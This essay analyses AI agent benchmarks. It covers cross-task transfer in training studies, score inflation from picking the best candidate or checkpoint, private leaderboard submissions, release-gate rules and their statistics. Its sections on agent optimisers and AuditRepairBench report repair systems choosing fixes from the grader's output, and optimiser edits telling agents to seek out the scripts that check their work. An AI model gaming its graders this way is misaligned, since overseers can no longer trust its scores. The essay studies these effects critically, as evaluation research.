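The table gives each model's score from *KARL*, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Slice | GLM 4.5 Air | Trained on TREC-Biogen | Trained on BrowseComp-Plus | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Biogen | 66.0 | 85.0 (+19.0) | 68.0 (+2.0) | 80.2 (+14.2) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 42.2 (−2.5) | 59.6 (+14.9) | 58.5 (+13.8) |
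| FreshStack | 52.9 | 56.7 (+3.8) | 51.6 (−1.3) | 55.2 (+2.3) |
| FinanceBench | 72.7 | 68.3 (−4.4) | 77.0 (+4.3) | 76.0 (+3.3) |
| QAMPARI | 45.9 | 50.8 (+4.9) | 44.1 (−1.8) | 47.8 (+1.9) |
| PMBench | 33.4 | 37.5 (+4.1) | 32.4 (−1.0) | 35.7 (+2.3) |
| Total | 52.6 | 56.8 (+4.2) | 55.5 (+2.9) | 58.9 (+6.3) |
| Change without the target slices | | +1.2 | +0.4 | +2.5 |

Training on TREC-Biogen raised the total by 4.2 points, but 3.2 of those, about three quarters, came from a 19-point gain on that slice. On the other five slices, the model improved by an average of only 1.2 points, from 49.9 to 51.1. For the model trained on BrowseComp-Plus, that slice accounts for 87% of the rise in the total, and the other five improved by an average of 0.4 points. A company that never needs medical reports should expect a gain closer to 1.2 points than 4.2.

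Including the trained slice in the total score can also change which model ranks first. The model trained on TREC-Biogen beats the untrained Qwen 3.5 by 56.8 to 55.5 on the total, but trails it by 51.1 to 52.9 when TREC-Biogen is excluded.

Even the gain on TREC-Biogen may overstate the improvement in report writing. The four example questions came from the 65 evaluation questions, whereas the examples for constraint search came from 600 BrowseComp-Plus questions that Databricks did not use for scoring. The filter removed paraphrases, but a generated question could still share an evaluation question's subject, style and level of detail. Training also used the same collection of abstracts as the evaluation. Some of the 19-point gain might therefore disappear on reports about other material, such as company filings.

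The changes on the other slices partly follow the correlations between slices across the ten untrained models. The model trained on TREC-Biogen gained most on QAMPARI, the slice that correlates most strongly with TREC-Biogen, and lost most on FinanceBench, which correlates least. The model trained on BrowseComp-Plus gained most on FinanceBench, its most strongly correlated slice, and lost most on QAMPARI, its least correlated. The slices in between follow this pattern less closely. TREC-Biogen training raised PMBench by 4.1 points despite a correlation of 0.41, and BrowseComp-Plus training lowered FreshStack slightly despite a correlation of 0.78.

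### Whether the changes could be chance

The TREC-Biogen model's scores fell by 4.4 points on FinanceBench and 2.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus. These drops look like interference, but neither is large enough to establish it, because each is smaller than its standard error. If the two FinanceBench scores are treated as separate samples of 150 questions, their difference has a standard error of 5.3 points. The standard error for the BrowseComp-Plus drop is 4.6 points.

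A paired comparison usually halves the variance. That would make the standard error on FinanceBench 3.7 points, and the fall could still easily be due to chance. But the data don't rule out serious damage either, because the unpaired 95% range for the change runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 6.

The gains on the trained slices are too large to be due to chance. Of the 14 changes on untrained slices, only the TREC-Biogen model's 4.9-point gain on QAMPARI exceeds two standard errors, partly because QAMPARI's 1,000 questions make its standard error smaller. With 14 changes, one that large could still occur by chance.

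Training adds another source of uncertainty, because a second run with the same settings would produce a somewhat different model. Adding test questions wouldn't show how different. Databricks generated four answers per question when it measured costs. It may also have averaged several attempts for the scores, since 68.3 on FinanceBench is halfway between 102 and 103 correct answers out of 150, though partial credit could also explain that. But repeated attempts by one trained model don't measure variation between training runs, and *KARL* reports no repeated training runs or margins of error on its scores.

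### Whether mixed training transfers better

The scores in *KARL* offer little support for its claim that models trained on varied kinds of search "generalize substantially better" than models trained on one benchmark. On the four slices that Databricks didn't use to train any model, the mixed model averages 53.7, the TREC-Biogen model 53.3, the BrowseComp-Plus model 51.3 and the original 51.2. The mixed model leads the TREC-Biogen model by 0.4 points, with a standard error of up to 2.9.

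The mixed model has a higher average across the four slices than the TREC-Biogen model, but only because it leads by 7.7 points on FinanceBench. The TREC-Biogen model scores higher on each of the other three slices, averaging 48.3 to the mixed model's 46.2, though its extra round of training may have helped.

The mixed model improved on all six slices, while the TREC-Biogen model got worse on two and the BrowseComp-Plus model on three. If gains and losses were equally likely, the four slices the mixed model wasn't trained on would all improve one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence that mixing the tasks prevents losses.

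Databricks also compared the mixed model with a distilled one, which it made by training GLM 4.5 Air to imitate attempts by the two single-task models. It tested both with parallel sampling, in which a model answers a question several times and combines the answers. Parallel sampling raised the distilled model's average on the two training slices from 69.1 to 75.3, but its average on the other four rose only from 59.4 to 59.6. The mixed model improved on both groups. *KARL* concludes that reinforcement learning taught more general search skills than imitation did.

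That comparison covers two ways of training on both tasks, so it can't show that training on two tasks is better than training on one. The distilled model's starting score of 59.4 is also surprisingly high, given that the mixed model averages 53.7 on the same four slices with one attempt and 59.6 with three. If the distilled model reached 59.4 with a single attempt, it had transferred better than the mixed model before any parallel sampling.

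The results for the mixed model are more persuasive. With twenty attempts, it still beat GLM 4.5 Air on every slice, by between 1.9 points on FinanceBench and 5.9 on TREC-Biogen, so a modest gain on untrained slices is plausible. But training raised the mixed model's average on those slices by only 2.5 points, while making ten parallel attempts instead of one raised it by 9. The main results don't include parallel-sampling scores for the single-task models, so it is unclear whether the mixed model would keep its small lead over them.

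All of these results come from Databricks, which assembled the suite, trained the models and graded them. Outsiders cannot reproduce the PMBench results because the questions and notes are private.

### What the models learned

One experiment suggests why training on constraint search helped the other slices so little. Databricks tried using one model for the searching and another for the summaries of long histories that the harness requires. The BrowseComp-Plus scores were:

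| Model that searches | Summaries by GLM 4.5 Air | Summaries by the BrowseComp-Plus model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44% | 54% |
| BrowseComp-Plus model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the summariser raised the score by 10 points, while replacing only the searcher raised it by 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from better summarising, which agents need only on long tasks. The mixed model averaged 44 seconds to begin its answer on BrowseComp-Plus and between 6 and 11 seconds on the other slices, where it would seldom have had much history to summarise.

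Training also taught the mixed model to stop searching sooner. GLM 4.5 Air had often kept searching long after it had the evidence. On 87 constraint-search questions for which the models found all the necessary documents, the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32, and accuracy rose from 53% to 71%.

But the mixed model also stopped too early more often than the original. On one question about sports statistics, it retrieved the figures it needed but kept searching for a ready-made total instead of calculating one, and stopped after 13 searches without answering. *KARL* suggests that the model may have learned to associate short attempts with correct ones, and proposes adding arithmetic to the training. The mixed model's FinanceBench score rose, so this case is not evidence of a general decline in arithmetic, but it shows how a habit that saves effort on most questions can cause failures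 on others.

### Larger effects between unrelated tasks

KARLBench's slices all use the same search tool. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, used five tasks with less in common: household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld, databases, questions about a knowledge graph, operating-system commands and online shopping. They trained one copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each task and tested every copy on all five.

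| Task trained on | Change on that task | Average change on the other four | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | +81.0 | −1.4 | +15.1 |
| Databases | +25.5 | −0.5 | +4.7 |
| Knowledge graph | +36.9 | +5.3 | +11.6 |
| Operating system | +13.8 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Online shopping | +42.7 | +2.6 | +10.6 |

Training on household chores raised the total score the most, even though the agent got worse on the other tasks on average. The small averages in the third column also combine large gains and large losses. Training on any task other than the one being scored raised the operating-system score by 8 to 17 points and the database score by 1 to 10. It lowered the knowledge-graph score by 5 to 13 points and the household score from 8.7 to between 0 and 5.7.

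Zhang and colleagues describe the single-task agents as failing to generalise, which fits the household and knowledge-graph scores but not the operating-system ones. The agent trained on databases scored 43.1 on operating-system tasks, while the agent trained on those tasks scored 39.8. Each kind of training may have taught the model to issue valid commands, which would help particularly with databases and operating systems. The researchers ran each test four times, and the larger changes far exceed the variation between those runs.

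A single model trained on all five tasks avoided the losses. It averaged 67.7, almost the same as the 67.8 obtained by taking the best specialist for each task. Because tasks that differ in length and difficulty improve at different speeds, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the training signal to have the same average and spread for every task. In a separate comparison, leaving out this step lowered the five-task average from 65.0 to 59.4.

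Training on a mixture of tasks can avoid losses on those tasks without improving performance much on new ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 33.2 points on the five training tasks, but its score on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use that was not in the training mixture, rose only from 59.9 to 61.4. The researchers did not report BFCL-v3 scores for single-task agents, so it is unclear whether training on the mixture transferred better than training on one task would have.

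### What makes a training task transfer

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training an agent on one environment usually lowered its scores on others. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used four environments: ALFWorld, online shopping, the simulated science laboratory SciWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one environment and tested it on the others, using two starting models and running each experiment three times with different random seeds. Of 18 scores on tasks outside the training environment, 16 were lower than before training.

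The suite average can rise even when the score on every untrained task falls. Training one of the starting models on ALFWorld raised its ALFWorld score from 21.9 to 82.5 and its four-task average from 23.1 to 33.2, but shopping fell from 38.3 to 30.5, Sokoban from 14.1 to 9.8 and SciWorld from 18.0 to 10.0. The average of those three tasks fell from 23.5 to 16.8.

Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more of the model's other abilities than training on the more realistic household simulation did, including on the SciWorld laboratory tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task requires. They call the evidence indicative, since four environments are too few to separate these two features from others.

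They tested the role of information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent read in half of its training attempts, such as the colour of a wall in a task about slicing an apple. In all six experiments, the combined score on untrained tasks was 6% to 43% higher than with ordinary training. But only one of the 15 scores on untrained tasks ended up above its level before training.

Earlier training also affected what the model forgot. One of the starting models had learned from example attempts at three of the four environments. Later reinforcement learning hurt its scores on two of these, ALFWorld and online shopping, less than it hurt the other model's. But its score on Sokoban, which the examples had not included, suffered more than the other model's did. An evaluator who tested only ALFWorld and shopping would have concluded that the examples made the model more robust.

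### Losses outside the suite

Every KARLBench slice involves searching documents, so the slice scores cannot show whether search training has harmed mathematics or coding. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this damage in the search agent of Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Reinforcement learning on search tasks alone raised the agent's scores on all five internal search tests, including an increase from 0.43 to 0.79 out of 1 on finding facts.

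After search training, scores fell on 15 of 18 tests of coding, mathematics, science and reasoning, and rose on the other 3. The average change across all 18 was a loss of 2 points. The largest loss was 8 points, on the Chinese version of a mathematics test, and a reasoning test called BBEH Mini lost 5.6. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, but 15 falls out of 18 would be very unlikely if search training had no effect. However, the tests are not fully independent, since two appear in both Chinese and English.

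Tencent then continued the search training while adding problems from the damaged subjects. The simplest form of mixed training, rewarding correct answers to these problems, left 12 of the 18 scores below the original model's. Tencent got better results by training four specialist models, in mathematics, coding, logic and science, and teaching the search agent to match the relevant specialist's choice of each word. This brought 14 of the 18 scores above the original model's and kept nearly all of the improvement in search. Mixing tasks therefore does not always prevent interference, and the training method can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

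These results again come from a developer testing its own product. But the developer had good reason to want a search agent that lost no general ability, so the losses it reported are more credible.

### Transfer within one kind of task

Skills carry over more easily when tasks differ in difficulty rather than in kind. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on text adventures with two rooms and three objects. Its success rate in eight-room worlds rose from 7% to 51%, compared with 68% for a model trained in eight-room worlds.

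In the same experiments, varied practice did not always transfer better than practice on a single task. The researchers tested several models in worlds with eight rooms and twelve objects. A model trained only in worlds with many rooms succeeded 51% of the time, and one trained only in worlds with many objects succeeded 27% of the time. A model given the same total amount of training, split equally between the two, succeeded 34% of the time.

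A slice can also cover its own kind of work too narrowly. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions exactly, has 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Many developers generate training data for it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench.

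Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, and *LIFT* (2026), which introduces another test of this kind, likewise presents IFBench as a way to counter overfitting to IFEval. But the builders of IFBench deliberately chose challenging instructions, so part of the gap reflects greater difficulty. Comparing the same model before and after training avoids this problem. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's 25 types and 29 others, none of them from IFBench:

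| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general quality of answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Training raised the score by 19.1 points on IFBench, which tests instruction types the model had never practised, and by 11.1 points on IFEval. The IFBench gain was larger partly because the IFEval score had less room to rise. Training cut failures by 59% on IFEval and by 26% on IFBench. By either measure, much of the skill carried over to the new types.

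Training on prompts that combined several instructions improved scores on both tests, even when they combined more instructions than the test prompts did. The range of numbers in the instructions also mattered. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20, while training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

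The same training lowered the general quality of the answers. One prompt contained a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words and include words such as "call" and "shoulder". The model's answer left out the shop and repeated the required words over and over. The program that graded the training attempts had checked only whether they followed the instructions, so solving the problem did not raise the score.

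Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a second reward. An attempt that followed the instructions earned an extra point if a separate model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, close to its original 33.5, and IFEval was still 5 points above its starting level. But IFBench fell back to 30, so the model lost most of its improvement on new instructions. A developer who tracked only IFEval and AlpacaEval would have missed that loss.

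## What choosing the best-scoring candidate does to the score

A developer can raise a suite score without training anything, by testing several versions of an agent and keeping the one that scores highest. Luck inflates the winning score by an amount that depends on the number of candidates, the size of the errors in the scores and how much the candidates differ in true ability.

### How much of the winning score is luck

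Suppose a team writes 20 prompts that happen to be equally good, and each prompt's score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Some prompts will score above their true level and some below, and the team will keep one that scored above it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average inflation is:

inflation of the winner's score = standard error × c

Here c is the average highest value among that many random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

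| Candidates | c | Inflation with a standard error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.9 |

The first few candidates inflate the best score the most. Going from one candidate to ten adds 2.3 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.1. The inflation is greater on small slices because their standard errors are larger. On PMBench, where the standard error can be as high as 6.3 points, the best of 20 equally good prompts could score nearly 12 points too high.

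The errors are rarely independent, because every candidate answers the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores without affecting which prompt wins. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation r, selection inflates the score by √(1 − r) times the amount in the table. For 20 candidates, the inflation is 2.0 points when r is 0.5 and 0.9 points when r is 0.9.

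Choosing the highest score is still sensible when the candidates differ in ability. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the error, the best of 20 will score about 4 points above the group's average, and half of that lead will reflect real ability. If the standard deviation of their abilities is 3 points, the winner will score about 6.3 points above average, and 5 of those points will be real. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as if the team had tested only one candidate.

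Running the winner on new questions of the same kind removes the inflation from its score. Running it again on the same questions removes only the part that came from luck in the first run. The prompt may also happen to suit those questions, for example because it contains advice about cash flow statements and the slice has several questions on them. If the two kinds of luck contribute equally to the variance, the winner of 20 will still score about 1.4 points too high on a second run of the same questions.

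### Checkpoints, settings and repeated attempts

A training run that saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 100 steps for 2,000 steps produces 20 candidates. A team that ships the checkpoint with the highest suite score is using the suite to choose, so luck tends to inflate that score. The inflation is smaller than it would be for the best of 20 unrelated prompts, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and their errors overlap.

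Running a model at different settings also produces more candidates. *KARL* reports the best result over three levels of reasoning effort for the Claude and GPT models, and it gives every rival the better of its results with and without automatic summaries of its history. Databricks seems to have chosen one setting per model rather than the best for each slice, because an appendix describes reporting "the highest-scoring configuration" and names medium effort for both GPT models and high effort for all the Claude models.

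Suppose a model has six equally good settings, and half the variance in their scores comes from the shared questions. With the largest standard errors that KARLBench's question counts allow, picking the setting with the best total inflates that total by about 1.6 points. Picking the best setting separately for each slice inflates the total by about 3.6 points, because the errors on different slices no longer cancel out.

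The choice of settings favours the rivals over Databricks' own model, but it helps some rivals more than others. The open-weight rivals had only two settings to choose from, which would add about 0.7 points instead of 1.6. If Databricks tried and dropped other versions of its own model, that selection would have favoured its own model.

*KARL* also reports a score of 70.4 on BrowseComp-Plus for a method that explores several search trees and combines their answers by weighted vote. That score is for 17 trees. Databricks compared various numbers of trees and three ways of combining the answers on the same 230 questions. If it chose 17 trees because they gave the highest score, part of the score is due to luck.

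The most extreme form of selection keeps only the best-scoring attempt at each question. *KARL* calls the resulting score max@k, where k is the number of attempts. On report synthesis, the untrained model scored 66.0 with one attempt. Its best of eight attempts matched the 85.0 that the model trained on that task scored with one, so selection added about 19 points. Databricks reasonably used max@k to study what training had added, but a customer has no answer key for picking the best report.

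### Tuning prompts and harness code

An agent optimiser is software that edits a prompt or a harness, runs the result on some tasks, and keeps edits that raise the score. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested three optimisers on difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each started from the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 runs to improve it on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the improved agents on those 12 tasks plus 10 new ones.

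GEPA, which rewrites prompts, raised the pass rate on the 12 tuned tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. But its agent scored 54.5% across all 22 tasks, below the original agent's 56.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA had overfitted.

They ran each task twice, so the percentages convert into small numbers of successful runs:

| Agent | Tuned tasks (24 runs) | All tasks (44 runs) | New tasks only (20 runs) |
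|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 |

The last column comes from subtracting the first count from the second. It matches the only result the paper gives for the new tasks alone, 65.0% for RELAI-VCL.

GEPA scored two runs higher on the tuned tasks and one run lower on the full set. On the new tasks alone, it scored three runs lower out of 20, which is about one standard error. These differences are consistent with overfitting but could easily be due to chance.

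The prompt is better evidence. It grew from 5 lines to 103, and much of the new text was lessons for three named tasks. One lesson, for a web server setup task, specified which file the server had to provide and which folder to put it in. That may well help on the web server task, but it can't help on a task about assembling DNA. After a second round of tuning on all 22 tasks, the prompt had 195 lines, including lessons for two more named tasks, and the agent's score rose to 72.7%.

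RELAI-VCL had the highest score at each stage, though Meta Harness was ahead by one run on the new tasks alone. All three researchers work for RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL. The method sensibly rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. Its edits don't name any tasks, but they tell the agent to look for the scripts that will check its work and find out what those scripts require. This could help on any Terminal-Bench task but do little for a customer whose work comes with no such script.

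Meta Harness shows that a team should keep the old version as one of the candidates. In the second round, every edit scored worse than the existing agent, yet the study's final score is for one of those edits. That edit scored 59.1%, while the existing agent had scored 68.2% on the same tasks.

### Private submissions to a leaderboard

Readers of a public leaderboard may not know how many candidates a developer tried. Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Developers can test unreleased versions under false names before deciding which to release. The operator's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models.

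In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was then preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. To test how much extra submissions help, they entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

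The researchers also ran a simulation but describe its result inconsistently. In the main text, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but in a summary box they report about 100 points from testing 10.

Arena, as the operator is now called, replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error.

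The overlap does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences. With margins of about 21 points either way, the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. If 27 equally good versions had the same margins, the best would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's estimate is lower partly because 3,000 votes give a narrower margin. Both figures are far below 100, and larger gains would have to come from real differences between versions, as Arena argues.

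A version that is really better on Arena may not be better elsewhere. After Meta released Llama 4, Arena's operator said the company had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly available version to the site.

The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and believe that only some developers knew they could submit several versions. Arena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit several versions if there was capacity. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena is defending its own policy and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

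Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) instead marked a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and kept that label until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar label to any model tested privately before release, and still allows developers to test several versions.

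New votes bring new prompts, so they correct for both kinds of luck. How quickly they do so depends on whether the old votes are kept. If Arena combined 3,000 private votes that were 11 points too favourable with 2,000 new ones, the score would still be 6.6 points too high. Using only votes from after the release would remove the inflation at once but widen the margin of error.

### Agents that read the grader's output

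Some agents choose among candidates within a single run, as when a program-repair agent writes several fixes, compares them and submits one. It can fairly choose by running the customer's own tests, because it will have those tests in ordinary use. But if it uses the grader that will later score it, it may choose a fix that this grader scores highly but another would not.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 60 repair systems in *AuditRepairBench*. When they changed only the grader and kept the tasks and agents the same, the typical system moved about three places in the ranking. They traced four of the seven swaps involving the top three places to systems that used grader output when choosing a fix. One system used the grader's written reasons, one had the verdict in its prompt, one sorted candidates by score, and one stored earlier scores.

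The researchers then hid this information from the part of each system that chose the fix, but left the final grader unchanged. The four systems moved 3.2 to 4.5 fewer places when the grader changed. The other three, whose swaps had causes such as variation in the grader's judgements, moved 0.6 to 1.1 fewer places. Targeted changes of under 50 lines of code cut the movement by 55% to 74%, while hiding information at random cut it by at most 7%. This is good evidence that reading the grader's output made these rankings less stable. The detailed results apply mainly to the 20 systems whose inner workings the researchers could monitor fully.

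### Using the same test many times

So far, the candidates could all have been built before any were scored. In ordinary development, each new version depends on how earlier versions scored, which can make the inflation much worse.

If someone submits 100 sets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, the luckiest set will score about 54%. They can do better by flipping the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answering each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets. The result will score about 60%, although on new questions it would still be right only half the time.

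The obvious defence is to use new questions for every decision, but this is expensive. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose revealing less about each score. Their method, designed for machine-learning competitions, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one point, and publishes the first submission's score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
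3. If it beats the published best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its rounded score as the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser shows the old best again.

With a margin of one point, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Private score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 72 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 73 |

The developer cannot tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse, and so cannot exploit small differences in score. The random-guess attack fails because it relies on identifying which guesses scored just above 50%. Another version of the method sets the margin automatically by testing whether the improvement is statistically significant.

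Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack. As submissions accumulated, the scores on an ordinary leaderboard soon became inaccurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. They also replayed the real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The two leaderboards barely differed in that test because little overfitting had occurred. The errors on Kaggle's own leaderboard were about what chance would produce.

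Repeated use of a test is therefore not always as harmful as the theory allows. People trying to build a better model do not usually combine random guesses, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit. But this was only one competition. An automatic optimiser with 200 runs and the logs of each failure can also learn much more from a test than a contestant who sees one number.

The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is of little use for small slices. Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 28,000 questions to be 95% sure that the published best is within 10 points of the truth after 20 submissions. If a team fixed all 20 candidates in advance, about 330 questions would give every score that accuracy. The formula covers the worst case, so the method may do well with far fewer questions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

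The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If one competitor submits under ten names, the leaderboard therefore needs ten times as much test data to maintain the guarantee. Private versions cause the same problem on Arena.

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a related method for checking for overfitting, called the reusable holdout. The developer can study one set of tasks freely but can use a second set only through a program. For each new version of the agent, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only that the version has not overfitted. If they are far apart, it reports the score on the second set with a little random noise added.

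Suppose a prompt scores 76 on the open tasks and 75 on the guarded ones. The program confirms the 76, and the developer learns almost nothing about the guarded tasks. If the next prompt scores 84 and 75, the program might report 75.6, and the developer learns that the gain was not real. The guarded set loses some of its value only when the developer has overfitted, so the developer can use it to check a huge number of prompts, as long as overfitting is not too frequent.

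For most agent suites, it is simpler and more practical to choose the winner on one set of tasks, then run it once on another set and report that second score. BrowseComp-Plus is large enough for this, since a team could choose on the 600 questions that Databricks left out of its scoring and report the result on the other 230. PMBench is too small, because setting aside half of its 57 questions would give the final score a standard error of up to 9 points. A team would have to write more questions first.

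## Using the suite to decide on a release

A release gate is a rule for deciding from scores whether a new agent should replace the current one. Picking the best of twenty candidates isn't enough, because even the best may be worse than the agent customers already have. Under any rule, some bad agents will be released and some good ones held back, and the choice of rule determines which agents these are.

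### Four rules and their mistakes

| Rule | The agent ships if | A bad release it allows | A good release it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum average | The total reaches a set level, or beats the current agent's by a set amount | One slice falls sharply while another rises more | A large gain on the one slice customers use, too small to lift the total |
| Slice floor | Every slice reaches its own minimum | A slice with a floor of 70 drops from 85 to 71 | An agent one unlucky answer short on a small slice |
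| Regression margin | No slice falls further below the current agent's score than a set margin | A small loss at every release | A loss of 3 points on rare work and a gain of 20 on common work |
| Human review of exceptions | A person approves it despite a failed test, or sees no reason to stop it after a pass | An agent whose team argues well before a deadline | An agent with an unfamiliar style that the reviewer dislikes |

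A minimum average score is easy to automate. *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (Secchi, 2026) describes a Google Cloud tool that can test an agent whenever an engineer proposes a change to it. The engineer sets the lowest acceptable average for each measure, such as 4 out of 5, and a lower result blocks the change. This catches problems that ordinary software tests miss, such as a one-line edit to an agent's instructions that worsens its answers while the code still runs. But an agent that fails a fifth of its cases can still pass, because eight scores of 5 and two scores of 1 average 4.2.

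The minimum score for each slice has to reflect how hard that slice is. A minimum of 70 on every slice of KARLBench would block all ten untrained models, because they all score below 70 on PMBench.

A regression margin avoids this problem by comparing the candidate's score on each slice with the current agent's. But the baseline changes with every release, so an agent that loses 1.9 points on a slice each time will keep passing a two-point margin and be 9.5 points lower after five releases. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the drift.

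Reviewers can notice things that no slice measures. But if they see only the agents that failed a test, they can only make the gate more lenient, so they also need the power to block an agent that passed every test.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose Databricks had used KARLBench to decide whether its TREC-Biogen model should replace GLM 4.5 Air. The model would pass if the rule were that the average must rise by at least 2 points, since its average rose by 4.2. But it would fail a rule that no slice may drop by more than 2 points, because it lost 4.4 points on FinanceBench and 2.5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

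A company that mainly writes medical reports would want the new model, and one that mainly answers questions about company filings might not, but neither rule accounts for how the model will be used. With its 19-point gain on TREC-Biogen, the model would have passed the average rule even if its scores on the other five slices had fallen by a combined 7 points. The regression rule blocks the model because of two drops that may both be due to chance.

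The model trained on BrowseComp-Plus passes both rules even though it got worse on three slices, because its largest loss was 1.8 points. A company could instead require the two-point rise on the slices that developers did not train on. Of the three models, only the mixed one, which rose 2.5 points, would pass. That rule favors general improvement, but it would be a mistake for a company that had trained on reports because it needed reports.

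### The price of strictness

A check's false-alarm rate is the chance that it blocks an agent that is no worse than the current one. If a gate makes six independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The gate would block an unchanged system about one time in four. Lowering the rate for each check to 0.85% brings the overall chance back to 5%, but each check then needs a larger fall before it blocks anything. For FinanceBench, where a paired comparison has a standard error of about 3.7 points, the effect is considerable:

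| False-alarm rate per check | Measured fall that blocks release | Chance of catching a true 5-point fall | Chance of catching a true 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 points | 38% | 85% |
| 0.85% | 8.8 points | 15% | 62% |

The stricter standard of evidence misses 38% of ten-point declines, compared with 15% for the looser standard. More questions would help: with 600 instead of 150, the stricter standard would catch 62% of five-point declines.

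A flat margin of two points errs in the other direction, because chance alone often produces a drop that large on slices as small as KARLBench's. If the standard errors were as large as the question counts allow for a paired comparison, an equally good agent would appear to lose more than two points on PMBench 38% of the time and on QAMPARI about 10% of the time. It would fail on at least one of the six slices 87% of the time, and still more than 80% of the time if partial credit halved the variance on the four slices that use it. The TREC-Biogen model's failure under this rule is therefore very weak evidence against the model.

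### Deciding before the results arrive

Before seeing any scores, a team should write down the margins, the number of questions, the rules for repeating a test, and the versions of the tasks, grader and harness. Once it knows the scores, it can nearly always find a reasonable margin that its agent would pass.

The margin should depend on the consequences of a mistake. If an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, each percentage point lost on refunds means about 100 more mistakes a month, so a company that could tolerate 300 more would set a margin of three points. A wider margin might be acceptable for research summaries that an employee checks.

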